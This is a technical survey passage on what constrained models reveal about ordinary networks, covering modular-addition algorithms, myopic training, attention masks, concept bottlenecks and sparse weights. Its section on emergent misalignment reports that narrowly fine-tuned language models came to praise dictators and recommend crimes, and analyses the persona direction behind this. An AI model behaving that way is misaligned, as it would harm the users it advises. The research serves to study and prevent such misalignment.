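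This difference makes it possible to tell the algorithms apart. In the network with uniform attention, the score of the correct answer depended strongly on a − b, and the output responded almost identically to small changes in either number's embedding, as expected if only the sum of the embeddings mattered. Neither was true of the network with learned attention. For individual circles of the uniform-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in scores, and the Clock formula about 75%.

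### Weakening the constraint in steps

Zhong and colleagues then ran a constraint sweep between the two designs. If M is the matrix of attention shares and J is a matrix of ones, they used

M′ = αM + (1 − α)J

with α, which they call the attention rate, between 0 (uniform attention) and 1 (ordinary attention). In one-layer networks of width 128, the learned algorithm switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock as α increased. They also varied the width from 32 to 512, and found that wider networks needed a higher attention rate before they switched. Their explanation is that extra width makes the linear layers more capable but benefits attention less. Some networks near the boundary may combine the two algorithms, with some circles working as Clocks and others as Pizzas.

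Since the boundary rises with width, a wide enough network might learn the Pizza algorithm without any constraint. Zhong and colleagues trained networks of width 1,024 with ordinary attention and, after several tries, found one that met their definition of a Pizza. They also saw a Pizza-like pattern that appeared early in the training of a network with ordinary attention and later faded. Ordinary training could therefore produce the Pizza algorithm, although uniform attention made it much more likely.

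However, the sweep describes only some of the networks. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task arranged their numbers in circles, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. The others had lines or more complicated shapes, which Zhong and colleagues left mostly unexplained.

### One algorithm or two

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one algorithm. They based this on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets one identify a number from its remainders. For example, if a number from 0 to 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder leaves a set of candidates, and only 10 is in both sets.

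This works exactly only if the modulus has suitable factors, and 59 is prime, so it has none. According to McCracken and colleagues, networks do something similar with approximate sets. A neuron tuned to one of the circles responds to a group of numbers near each other on that circle, and the groups from several circles overlap at the correct answer. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of circles needed for a clear answer grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. Networks with one to four layers fitted this description, whether their attention was uniform, learned or absent.

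They compare it to a search procedure that two programmers implement with different data structures. At that level of description, the constraint on attention changed only the implementation. Whether a finding from the uniform-attention network carries over then depends on how specific it is. The finding that the network combines several periodic clues would carry over, but the finding that it never multiplies its inputs might not.

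A follow-up makes a stronger claim. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the two designs learn almost the same representations as well. They start from the observation that the input to a first-layer neuron is approximately

cos(2πfa/n + φ_L) + cos(2πfb/n + φ_R)

where n is the modulus, f identifies the circle, and φ_L and φ_R are shifts that the neuron has learned for the two numbers. If the two shifts are equal in every neuron for that circle, the neurons as a group can detect only the sum of the two points, as in the Pizza algorithm. If the shifts are independent, the neurons retain both points separately. Neither case gives the angle sum of the Clock algorithm.

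Across hundreds of trained networks, the shifts were mostly equal or nearly equal with both uniform and learned attention. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also examined the Clock network that Zhong and colleagues released. For one of its circles, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variation in the neurons' inputs, and the points filled a disc as they did in the released Pizza network. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally. The design choice that mattered was whether the network added the two embeddings or placed them side by side. Networks that placed them side by side kept the two points separate.

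This is good evidence that uniform attention changed the first layer less than it seemed. But the networks' outputs still differed in ways that Zhong and colleagues measured, such as how strongly the scores depended on a − b. Researchers have not settled on one account. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) cites both the discovery of two algorithms and the later unification, while *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) still describes the standard trained transformer as using the Clock.

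### Blocking gradients instead of information

Some constraints act only during training and leave every path in the network open. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) used one to find out why a language model's hidden states contain information about words it has not yet written.

"Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?" considers two explanations for why a model's hidden states at one position contain information that is useful at a later one. In *pre-caching*, the model computes something that is of no use at the current position because it will help later. In *breadcrumbs*, the model computes only what helps it predict the next word, and this happens to be useful later too. Both would leave the same kind of information in the hidden states, so finding it there doesn't show which explanation is right.

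The difference is in what training rewards. Let ℓ_j be the loss at position j, and θ_i the weights as the model uses them at position i. (The weights are the same at all positions, but it helps to label them separately.) The gradient for the whole text is

Σ_j ∇_{θ_j} ℓ_j + Σ_{i<j} ∇_{θ_i} ℓ_j

The first sum improves each position's computation for its own prediction. The second improves the computation at earlier positions to help later predictions, so it is the part that encourages pre-caching. Wu and colleagues trained models without the second sum, a method they call myopic training. Later positions can still attend to earlier ones, and the model can learn to use the information there, but the loss at a later position can't change how the model computes the earlier states.

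The *myopia gap* is the difference in loss between the best myopic model and the best model overall. A large gap means that good performance requires pre-caching, and a small gap means that breadcrumbs are nearly enough. Wu and colleagues prove that myopic training leads to a myopic model under certain conditions. One condition is a strong form of convexity that neural network losses generally lack, so the evidence for this result in real networks comes from the experiments.

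### A task that requires planning, and ordinary text

The first experiment used a task designed to reward pre-caching. At each position n, the network receives a random number x_n and a switch z_n, which is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. It has to output

y_n = z_n · Σ_{i=1}^{10} sin(10x_{n−i}) + (1 − z_n) · x_n

The network copies its input when the switch is off and needs the sines of ten earlier inputs when it is on. A two-layer transformer has too little capacity to compute ten sines at once, but it can produce the output if it has already computed one sine at each position, even though that sine doesn't help with the output there.

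Networks with ordinary training learned to pre-cache. Wu and colleagues could read sin(10x_n) from the hidden state at position n after the first layer, with a loss below 0.1 for every value of p they tried. The loss for myopic networks was between 0.97 and 1.26, where always answering zero gives 1.26. Pre-caching appeared even at p = 0.01, when the chance that none of the next ten positions will need a given sine is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%.

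The result for natural text was very different. Wu and colleagues trained networks with GPT-2's architecture and 124 million weights from scratch, on passages of up to 64 tokens:

| Training | Loss on new text |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 |

The estimated myopia gap is 0.12. With ordinary training, using earlier tokens reduced the loss by 2.05, and the myopic network kept about 94% of that reduction. Breadcrumbs therefore account for most of the benefit of context in this small model. The myopic network did slightly better than the ordinary one at the beginning of a text, where there is little earlier computation to draw on, but worse later.

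A small gap shows that a model could do nearly as well without pre-caching, but an ordinary model might still do a lot of it. To check, Wu and colleagues trained a second network that could devote all its computation to predicting the next word, because it took all its information about earlier positions from the frozen ordinary network. Its loss was 3.26, only 0.02 lower than the ordinary network's. Preparing for later words therefore did little to worsen the ordinary network's predictions of the next word.

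The gap grew with size in the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 2.8 billion weights, and at the largest size it was no longer negligible. But these models had already gone through ordinary pretraining, because the dataset was too small to train the larger ones from scratch. The myopic versions may have kept some pre-caching from that pretraining, which would make the measured gap too small, or they may not have trained long enough to reach the best myopic solution, which would make it too large. The trend is a reason not to apply the GPT-2 result to much larger models, but it doesn't show how large the gap would be in them.

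The designed task showed that gradient descent can produce pre-caching, even when the benefit is rare and comes later. It was a poor guide to how much pre-caching a small language model needs, because the network trained on the task had no other good way to reduce its loss.

*Gradient routing* blocks gradients to control where a network stores a capability. The builder labels some of the training data, for example texts on a dangerous subject, and lets those examples update only a chosen part of the network. If the capability ends up there, the builder can later remove it by deleting that part. The labelled examples cannot directly change the other weights, but those weights may still learn about the subject from related examples that nobody labelled. Because the builder chose the location, finding the capability there is not evidence of where an ordinary model would store it.

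### Masks as measurements

Researchers can also apply a mask to an ordinary trained model just to see what changes. They are then studying the naturally trained model itself, so they don't have to argue that a constructed network resembles it. However, the model never encountered the mask in training. If accuracy falls, the model may have needed the blocked information, or the mask may have disrupted it. The mask-only runs in CASE have this ambiguity. When Wang and colleagues masked the question, the accuracy of the reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 fell from 85.6% to 80.8% on ARC-Easy. When they combined the mask with fine-tuning, it reached 87.4%. The information the model needed was evidently available, but the original model could not fully use it by that route. Unchanged accuracy is easier to interpret, because it shows that the model can do without the blocked path, though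 it may use that path when it is open.

In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) used masks this way on Qwen3-235B, an openly available model with 235 billion weights. The model had to multiply four-digit numbers without writing any reasoning. As in Greenblatt's two-hop tests, filler such as counting up from 1 sometimes improved its accuracy, which suggests that the model works on the problem at the filler positions.

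Baherwani and colleagues tested whether the filler positions work on the question by blocking the filler from attending to anything before it. The answer could still attend to the question directly, but the hidden states at the filler positions could no longer contain information about it. This mask cuts off every route into the filler, which prevents the kind of leak that remains possible in CASE, where only one route out of the question is cut. In a test without worked examples in the prompt, accuracy was 57.3% with no filler, 60.9% with counting as filler and 60.7% with the filler masked. In a second set of runs, the corresponding figures were 41.8%, 47.2% and 48.8%. Masking therefore preserved nearly all of the benefit in the first set and all of it in the second, even though the filler positions could not have been working on the question. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that the filler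 may help by redistributing attention or shifting the position of the answer.

They don't extend this explanation to every kind of filler. With ten worked examples in the prompt and random numbers as filler, blocking attention from the filler to the examples lowered accuracy from 67.6% to 66.1%, while blocking attention from the filler to everything before it raised accuracy from 66.4% to 68.4%. It would be strange if blocking attention to the examples alone did harm but blocking attention to everything earlier, including the examples, helped. Each figure comes from 1,000 problems and has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so differences of this size may well be noise.

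## Low-rank adapters and emergent misalignment

*LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, now the usual way to train a small adapter on top of a frozen language model. It is popular because it takes little compute and memory, but it also restricts how training can change the model. Some well-known model organisms apply this restriction in its most extreme form, which might explain a few of the findings about them.

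### What an adapter can change

Let W be one of the model's weight matrices, with d rows and k columns. Full fine-tuning can change every entry of W. LoRA leaves W alone and adds a second term to its output:

h = Wx + (α/r) · BAx

Here x is the input, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The constant α sets the size of the addition. B starts at zero, so the model at first behaves exactly as before. The number r is the rank, and it limits how many independent directions the adapter can write along. Training adjusts r(d + k) numbers instead of d × k. For a matrix with 5,120 rows and columns, which is the width of the residual stream in the language model Qwen2.5-14B, this gives:

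| Training | Trainable numbers | Share of the full matrix |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 10,240 | 0.04% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 327,680 | 1.25% |
| Full fine-tuning | 26,214,400 | 100% |

Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough to adapt GPT-3 to a new task. They also argued that LoRA roughly converges to full fine-tuning as the rank rises.

At rank 1, B is a single column b and A is a single row a, so the addition is a multiple of

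b (a · x)

The input x affects the adapter's output, b(a · x), only through the number a · x. With b = (2, 1) and a = (1, −1), the input (3, 1) gives (4, 2) and the input (0, 1) gives (−2, −1). Every output of this adapter lies on the same line through the origin.

### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 6,000 coding answers with undisclosed security holes. The models then misbehaved on questions unrelated to code, for example by praising dictators or recommending crimes. According to Nadaf's account in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), 20% of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions, and 6% on 48 questions the team had fixed in advance. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared when the training prompts presented the same code as material for a security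 course, so the security holes alone were not enough to cause it.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues built simpler versions in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They replaced the code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of extreme sports, which misaligned models more often and left their answers more coherent. They also reduced the change to the model to a single rank-1 adapter. Such an adapter has one vector that reads from the input and one that writes to the output, so researchers can follow both through training. They set α to 256, which at rank 1 multiplies the adapter's output by 256.

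The rank limit fixes the form of the update, and the data train the model to give bad advice on one topic. Neither requires the model to misbehave on other topics, so it is a finding that it does. Two further findings are more doubtful because the rank limit may have produced them. The first is that a single direction in the model's internal activity controls the misbehaviour, but a rank-1 adapter can write along only one direction. The second is that the model switches abruptly from aligned to misaligned during training, but any change in the direction of training has to appear as a rotation of that one vector.

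### Testing the shared direction

Soligo, Turner and colleagues looked for the direction in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They averaged a model's internal activity over its misaligned answers and subtracted the average over its aligned ones. If v is this difference, scaled to length one, replacing x with

x − (x · v)v

deletes it from the residual stream, an operation called ablation. Soligo and colleagues found that this reduced misalignment in the organism the direction came from, and also in organisms with other training data and higher-rank adapters. As Nadaf summarises the result, organisms trained independently converge on nearly the same direction.

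Pushing activations along b could by itself cause a roughly one-dimensional change in later layers, so ablating a direction within a rank-1 organism is a weak test. The direction's transfer to other organisms is better evidence, because the rank limit does not force models trained on different data to share a direction.

Nadaf found something similar in Qwen2.5-14B before misaligning it. He had the model read the same answers after two instructions, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as careful, and recorded how its activity differed. In each of four subject areas, he kept the four main directions of this difference, and the four sets overlapped far more than chance would explain. The shared part existed before fine-tuning, so a low-rank adapter cannot have created it. Deleting it throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while deleting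 random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding it to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers.

However, when Nadaf deleted the structure during fine-tuning, the model also failed to learn the narrow bad advice. The deletion may have removed the model's ability to represent any bad character, which would prevent misalignment for a less interesting reason. Deleting the same structure from a model that was already misaligned removed only 36% of the misalignment.

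The shared direction does not extend to every kind of training data. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared models trained on advice with models trained on code. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the average cosine was 0.77 between the directions from medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between those from medical advice and insecure code. A cosine of 1 means the directions are identical, 0 means they are perpendicular and −1 means they are opposite. Deleting the insecure-code direction from the medical-advice model raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.48% to 15.28%, whereas deleting the model's own direction lowered it to 1.30%. The three advice datasets of Turner and colleagues are alike in form, so agreement among model organisms trained on them overstated how general the direction is.

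Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on bad medical advice, with no limit on the rank of the weight change. Deleting the model's own misalignment direction in a band of layers reduced misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8%. Deleting it in all layers reduced them to 3.1% but made the answers less coherent. Deleting the direction they had obtained from insecure code did not reduce misalignment. They also rebuilt the model from only the largest components of its weight change. Misalignment rose steadily as they restored more components, and approached its full rate only when they had restored many. One direction in the activations therefore matters a good deal in this model, but the weight change behind it has many dimensions, which a rank-1 organism cannot show.

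### Weakening the rank limit

Drake and Eberstadt also varied the rank, which makes their experiment a constraint sweep. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on Betley and colleagues' insecure code, with secure code as a control, and sampled 800 answers per model to the eight selected questions. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

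| LoRA rank | Misaligned, of all answers | Misaligned, of coherent prose answers | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 3.2% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 5.4% |

With full fine-tuning, about 0.3% of answers were misaligned. The rank-1 model, the most tightly constrained, was over thirty times as likely to give a misaligned answer, so using its rate to predict the result of full fine-tuning on this data would give a large overestimate.

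Models trained at higher ranks answered more questions with code, which could explain part of the fall because it leaves fewer answers that could express a misaligned opinion. But the rate also fell among coherent prose answers. In a related check, Drake and Eberstadt prompted a fully fine-tuned version of Qwen's coding model to reason before answering. This raised the share of prose answers from 26% to about 90%, and at most 1.8% of the coherent ones were misaligned.

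The comparison across ranks has only one training run per rank. It gave a rate of 5.1% at rank 32, but the main comparison between LoRA and full fine-tuning, which covers several random seeds, gave 3.4% at that rank. A third rank-32 model, the baseline for a test of remedies, gave 4.75%. The gap between ranks 8 and 32 in the table is not much larger than this spread. The gap between ranks 1 and 64 is far larger, so the evidence for the overall decline is stronger than the evidence for the individual steps. The difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning has the strongest support. It appeared in all four repeated runs and in both the base and instruction-tuned models. The rate under full fine-tuning stayed near zero across several learning rates and up to three passes through the data.

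### A change of sign

Drake and Eberstadt also measured the cosine between the model's misalignment direction and the change that training made in its internal activity. It was +0.17 at rank 1, +0.11 at rank 32 and +0.05 at rank 64. Under full fine-tuning it was −0.10, so the model had moved slightly away from misalignment. They conclude that full fine-tuning is a different operation from LoRA and not its high-rank limit, contrary to what one would expect from Hu and colleagues' argument.

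The tested ranks are too low to settle this. They stop at 64, while the matrices allow ranks in the thousands, and a cosine that falls from 0.17 to 0.05 might cross zero at some higher rank. Drake and Eberstadt's second argument is stronger. They reduced the full weight change to its largest components, as they did for the medical model, and the cosine was −0.12 even with one component left. If full fine-tuning had first done what LoRA does and then added to it, the cosine for the largest components should have been positive.

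The sign should be interpreted cautiously for two reasons. First, full fine-tuning on secure code moved the model in the same direction by nearly the same amount, with an average cosine of −0.065 over four runs, compared with −0.073 for insecure code. The reversal is therefore weak evidence about how the model handles harmful data in particular. Second, Drake and Eberstadt derived the misalignment direction from misaligned LoRA models, which favours a positive result for those models. That bias cannot account for the whole trend, since their standard rank was 32 and the rank-1 model scored higher.

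### The persona as a shortcut

One proposed explanation for broad misalignment after low-rank fine-tuning on insecure code is that the model already contains a misaligned "persona", a representation of a malicious or reckless speaker who would plausibly write such code. On this account, a low-rank adapter has too little capacity to learn the narrow skill separately, so it lowers the loss by strengthening the persona, which also produces the broad misbehaviour. Full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn the skill separately, so strengthening the persona brings no benefit.

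They tested this by shifting the model's activations along the persona direction and measuring the training loss. Before fine-tuning, the loss on insecure code fell with a slope of −0.52. After full fine-tuning, the slope was about −0.004, as expected if the persona no longer helped reduce the loss. But before fine-tuning the slope was also −0.37 on secure code, so most of the initial benefit is not specific to insecure code. The last column of the ladder table also fits the account poorly. The rank-1 model was the most misaligned but wrote very little insecure code, so the persona seems to have been a poor substitute for the skill of writing it.

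Saved versions from the full fine-tuning run fit the account better. Misaligned answers stayed at or below 0.75% at every saved step, while insecure code had already risen from 3.1% at step 11 to 13.9% at step 67. The model therefore did not adopt the persona first and drop it later. Drake and Eberstadt also ruled out that full fine-tuning avoided misalignment merely by changing the weights more. When they penalised large weight changes, the model lost its narrow skill, but misalignment stayed at or below about 1%.

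The best evidence comes from deleting the persona direction during rank-32 LoRA training. This left 2.0% of coherent prose answers misaligned, compared with 5.1% when a random direction was deleted. The model still wrote insecure code at a similar rate (8.0% versus 10.4%). This result comes from one run, as do the loss measurements and the test with penalised changes.

### Other data and other models

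The basic finding of Turner, Soligo and colleagues, that narrow bad advice can cause broad misalignment, does not depend on the low rank of their adapters, because it also appears under full fine-tuning. Fully fine-tuned 32B models gave misaligned answers about 22% of the time after training on bad medical advice and about 1% after training on good medical advice. A 7B model reached about 24%. Risky financial advice gave 13.9% and extreme sports 6.4%.

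The pattern across ranks also did not appear in smaller models. In Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, insecure code produced misaligned answers at most about 2% of the time at every rank, with no peak at rank 1. Consistent with this, moving the 7B model towards the persona did not reduce its loss on insecure code. By contrast, Drake and Eberstadt cite a report that full fine-tuning on insecure code did misalign GPT-4o, a model from another family. The claim that less capacity means more misalignment therefore rests on one dataset and one size of one model.

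To reconcile these results, they propose that capacity matters only when the training data are "far" from broad misalignment. In their account, bad advice is near, so a model that learns it becomes misaligned whatever the method. Insecure code is far, at least for Qwen2.5-32B, so only an adapter with little capacity learns it through the persona. Ranking the four datasets by how much the persona helps lower the loss correctly predicted the order of misalignment. Explicit harm in the data does not explain that order, since the sports data scored highest for it but caused less misalignment than the other two kinds of advice. However, four datasets are few, and a direct measure of distance barely separated medical advice from code.

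Other teams' findings make some version of this idea more plausible. Li and colleagues measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from the training data in the model's internal activity before fine-tuning. The nearer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm over 12 combinations of model and dataset. They also rewrote training sets from advice into code or from code into advice, and this change of format alone cut misalignment by 52.5% on average. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) varied topic and task separately, using adapters on models with 7 to 14 billion weights. Misalignment spread more readily to prompts with the same task, such as giving advice, than to prompts on the same topic. The eight selected questions are open-ended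 and closer in form to requests for advice than for code, which may be one reason the advice organisms score so highly on them.

Changing the dataset can also reverse a remedy's effect. Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned a 7B model on bad medical advice while steering its activity away from the persona. Misaligned answers rose from about 24% to about 50% in three repeated runs, while random steering caused no such rise. They suggest that training compensated for the steering by building the persona more strongly. A defence developed on a low-rank organism trained on code therefore needs separate testing on fully fine-tuned models and on other data. The result does not contradict the success of deletion at rank 32 because, as Nadaf points out, steering and deletion are different operations.

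Many people adapt large models with LoRA to reduce costs, and a low-rank organism resembles their models more closely than a fully fine-tuned one would. A low-rank organism is a weaker guide to a developer's own training, which changes all the weights.

### Switching back and forth

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) examined how stable emergent misalignment is. They trained Qwen2.5-14B in three phases that alternated between risky and safe financial advice, starting with risky advice in some runs and safe advice in others. One set-up followed the rank-1 organism, with α at 256, and the other used rank-32 adapters throughout the model.

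Risky advice misaligned the model at both ranks, which reproduces the main finding. Then 40 examples of safe advice were enough to realign it, and a second round of risky advice seemed to have no effect. This was because the safe answers, which Rao and colleagues had generated themselves, were much longer than the risky ones. After they matched the lengths, the second round misaligned the model again.

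They also looked for the abrupt transition that Turner and colleagues had reported. At each training step, they compared the adapter's vector with its values five steps earlier and five steps later to see whether it was moving straight or turning. The vector turned sharply near step 200 of the first phase, but the model's answers did not change at that point. Later phases had many smaller turns, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. The abrupt transition is therefore the least secure finding from the rank-1 organism, even leaving aside whether it would occur without the rank limit.

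Rao and colleagues conclude that the evidence for emergent misalignment is less robust than earlier work claimed. Nadaf objects that the difference in length was in Rao and colleagues' safe answers, not in Turner and colleagues' data, so it explains the apparent immunity but not the misalignment. Nadaf is right, and Rao and colleagues do not deny that the effect exists. But Nadaf's own results add to the doubts about insecure code. When he fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on insecure code, between 1.8% and 5.2% of answers were misaligned. The same code with an educational purpose gave between 4.5% and 8.0%, so the control that had defined the phenomenon did not work in this model.

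## Concept bottlenecks and sparse weights

Low-rank adapters restrict what training can change, while concept bottlenecks and sparse weights restrict the finished model so that people can read it. A concept bottleneck makes a model reach its answer through named concepts, and sparse weights leave each neuron with only a few connections. To learn about ordinary models from these designs, researchers need the constraint to work as intended and the constrained model to work like an unconstrained one. Concept bottlenecks have had trouble mainly with the first requirement, and sparse weights with the second.

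### From input to concepts to label

A concept bottleneck model classifies in two stages. An encoder scores an input, such as a photograph of a bird, on each concept in a fixed list, such as "has wings" or "has a hooked beak". A label predictor then predicts the species from these scores alone. The training data include the true concepts as well as the label, and the loss usually combines the errors of both stages. A person can check the scores and correct a wrong one, and the label predictor computes a new answer.

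The design guarantees that the label predictor receives nothing except the scores. But a score is a real number, which has room for much more than a yes or a no. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines the resulting leakage with mutual information, I(A;B), the average number of bits that A gives about B. A concept leaks information about the task if

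I(Ĉ;Y) > I(C;Y)

where Y is the label, C the true concept and Ĉ the model's representation of it.

Suppose a collection has equal numbers of snakes, robins and sparrows, and the only concept is "has wings". Picking out one of three equally likely animals takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. The true concept separates snakes from birds, but leaves one bit of doubt about the two thirds of pictures that show a bird, so

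I(C;Y) = 1.58 − ⅔ × 1 ≈ 0.92

Suppose the encoder now scores snakes 0.1, robins 0.6 and sparrows 0.9. Every score is correct when rounded to yes or no, but the label predictor can use the exact scores to distinguish all three animals. I(Ĉ;Y) is therefore the full 1.58 bits, and the 0.67 bits beyond what the true concept provides have leaked. The model can label every picture correctly, although the true concept alone allows at most two thirds. The concept loss does little to prevent this. It pushes both birds' scores towards 1, but scores of 0.98 and 0.99 would still distinguish them.

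Two papers use the differences in this example as measures. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) estimates I(Y;Ĉ|C), the information about Y that the scores add to the true concepts (0.67 bits here), by comparing the losses of a classifier trained on the true concepts and one trained on both the true concepts and the scores. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) uses the accuracy minus the best accuracy possible from the true concepts alone, a difference of one third here.

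### How much the bottleneck holds back

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that leakage follows from the training objective. The objective requires each score to encode its concept but doesn't prevent it from encoding anything else, so a score that encoded the entire picture would still satisfy it.

To measure the effect, they left some task-related image attributes off the concept list. They then calculated how much of the uncertainty about these attributes the model's representation removed, beyond what the true concepts explained. The table compares an ordinary network, a concept bottleneck model and their own stricter design at its strictest setting.

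| Dataset | Ordinary network | Concept bottleneck | Stricter design | Label accuracy, concept bottleneck | Label accuracy, stricter design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (simple objects) | 35.0% | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (simple objects) | 45.5% | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 19.8% | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
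| AwA2 (animals) | 1.5% | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

On CIFAR-10, the concept bottleneck kept nearly as much of the left-out information as the ordinary network did. The bird and animal results are less informative because even the ordinary network held little of that information. The clearest evidence comes from MPI3D, where the concept bottleneck predicted the object's shape almost perfectly, while the stricter design and two other variants that limit what the label predictor receives were right about a quarter of the time. Most of the concept bottleneck's accuracy therefore came from something other than the listed concepts.

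The stricter design adds random noise to the scores and a penalty that pulls each score towards a fixed value for its true concept, such as 3 for yes and −3 for no. In the example with wings, the penalty would bring the scores for robins and sparrows together, and the noise would hide any small difference that remained. The design worked completely on the two sets of simple objects but hardly at all on CIFAR-10. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing all the extra information is difficult when the images vary a lot.

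Kalampalikis and colleagues instead mask the connections between concepts and labels, so that each label depends only on the concepts an expert considers relevant, and they report less leakage. The mask restricts which concept scores a label can use but doesn't control what information those scores contain, much as the mask in CASE left information in the hidden states of the reasoning.

These results show why it is hard to learn about ordinary networks from these models. The leaky model performs like an ordinary network, but its concept scores only partly explain how it reaches its answers. Where the stricter design removed the leakage, the scores explained the model's answers better, but the model could no longer do the task in the same way.

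### When a person corrects a concept

Leakage can also cause a correction to make the model's prediction worse. When a person marks a concept as present, the usual procedure sets its raw score to the 95th percentile of the scores in the data, which in the example is the sparrows' score. Confirming that a robin has wings therefore makes the model classify it as a sparrow. Almudévar and colleagues found that correcting several concepts could increase the error of concept bottleneck models on real photographs, and that corrections worked better in their stricter design.

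Espinosa Zarlenga nevertheless defends some leakage, because concept lists are rarely complete. A strict model trained with only 22 concepts for the birds in CUB had a label accuracy of 47.6%. A hybrid model, which added 500 activations with no assigned meaning, reached 73.3% and predicted the concepts about equally well.

On this account, leakage is benign if it meets two conditions. C̄ᵢ is the part of the representation that a correction to concept i overwrites, and R is the rest, which corrections do not change. X is the input, and the subscript −i means all concepts except i.

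- *Sufficiency*: I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C). The rest contains whatever the input reveals about the label that the concepts miss.
- *Localisation*: I(Y;C̄ᵢ|Rᵢ,Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y;Cᵢ|C₋ᵢ). What concept i contributes to the label is in the part that a correction overwrites.

The model with wings fails the first condition because a single number holds both the concept and the species, so correcting that number destroys the leaked information. To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the loss, L_int, which is the label error after someone has set every concept to its true value. With this term, large hybrid models that had barely responded to corrections improved when people corrected their concepts.

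The hybrid model also used the concepts much as the strict model did. On average, 4.3 of the five most heavily weighted activations for each species matched the strict model's, compared with 4.5 for two strict models trained from different random seeds. Without L_int, the figure was 2.0. But we can learn little from the five largest weights about the combined effect of the 500 unnamed activations, which presumably account for the hybrid's advantage of nearly 26 points. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model can fully explain its predictions with an incomplete list of concepts. An incomplete list does fail to explain fully why a bird belongs to a species, but a strict model's answer depends only on the listed concepts, while the hybrid's also depends on the unnamed activations.

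### Corrections that do harm on the way

The two conditions are also too weak. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues including Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) prove that corrections can do unlimited harm even if localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes.

An invented case shows how this can happen. Birds and snakes are equally common, and the concept "has wings" determines the label. The encoder scores the concept wrongly in 10% of the pictures of each animal, and the rest of the representation contains a flag that is on for exactly those pictures. The label predictor learns to reverse the score whenever the flag is on, so it is always right. Both conditions hold, because the true concept determines the label, and so do the score and the flag together. If a person then corrects every wrong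 score, the flags stay on, the label predictor reverses the corrected scores, and the model gets 10% of the pictures wrong.

L_int would penalise this model, because it measures the error after all concepts are corrected. But a person who faces hundreds of concepts will probably correct only a few. Verghese and colleagues therefore trained hybrid models on 80 sets of 50 concepts from CUB and corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. With L_int, correcting all 50 slightly reduced the average loss, but in 91.2% of the orders the loss at some point rose above its value with no corrections. Adding a term that penalises any single correction that raises the loss reduced this share to 51.4%.

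The harm was small. The largest rise in loss averaged 0.0054 with L_int alone and 0.0004 with both terms, and label accuracy stayed near 78% throughout. But the harm was greater when the concepts left more of the task unexplained, which is when Espinosa Zarlenga recommends leakage.

### Transformers with few weights

Sparse weights are easier to verify, because one can count the zeros. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers at OpenAI on Python code. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They began by keeping all the weights and kept fewer and fewer over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

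A neuron with only a few connections is less able to take part in superposition, so constraining the weights to be sparse favours giving each concept its own neuron. The design guarantees sparsity, but it doesn't guarantee that people will be able to understand the resulting network.

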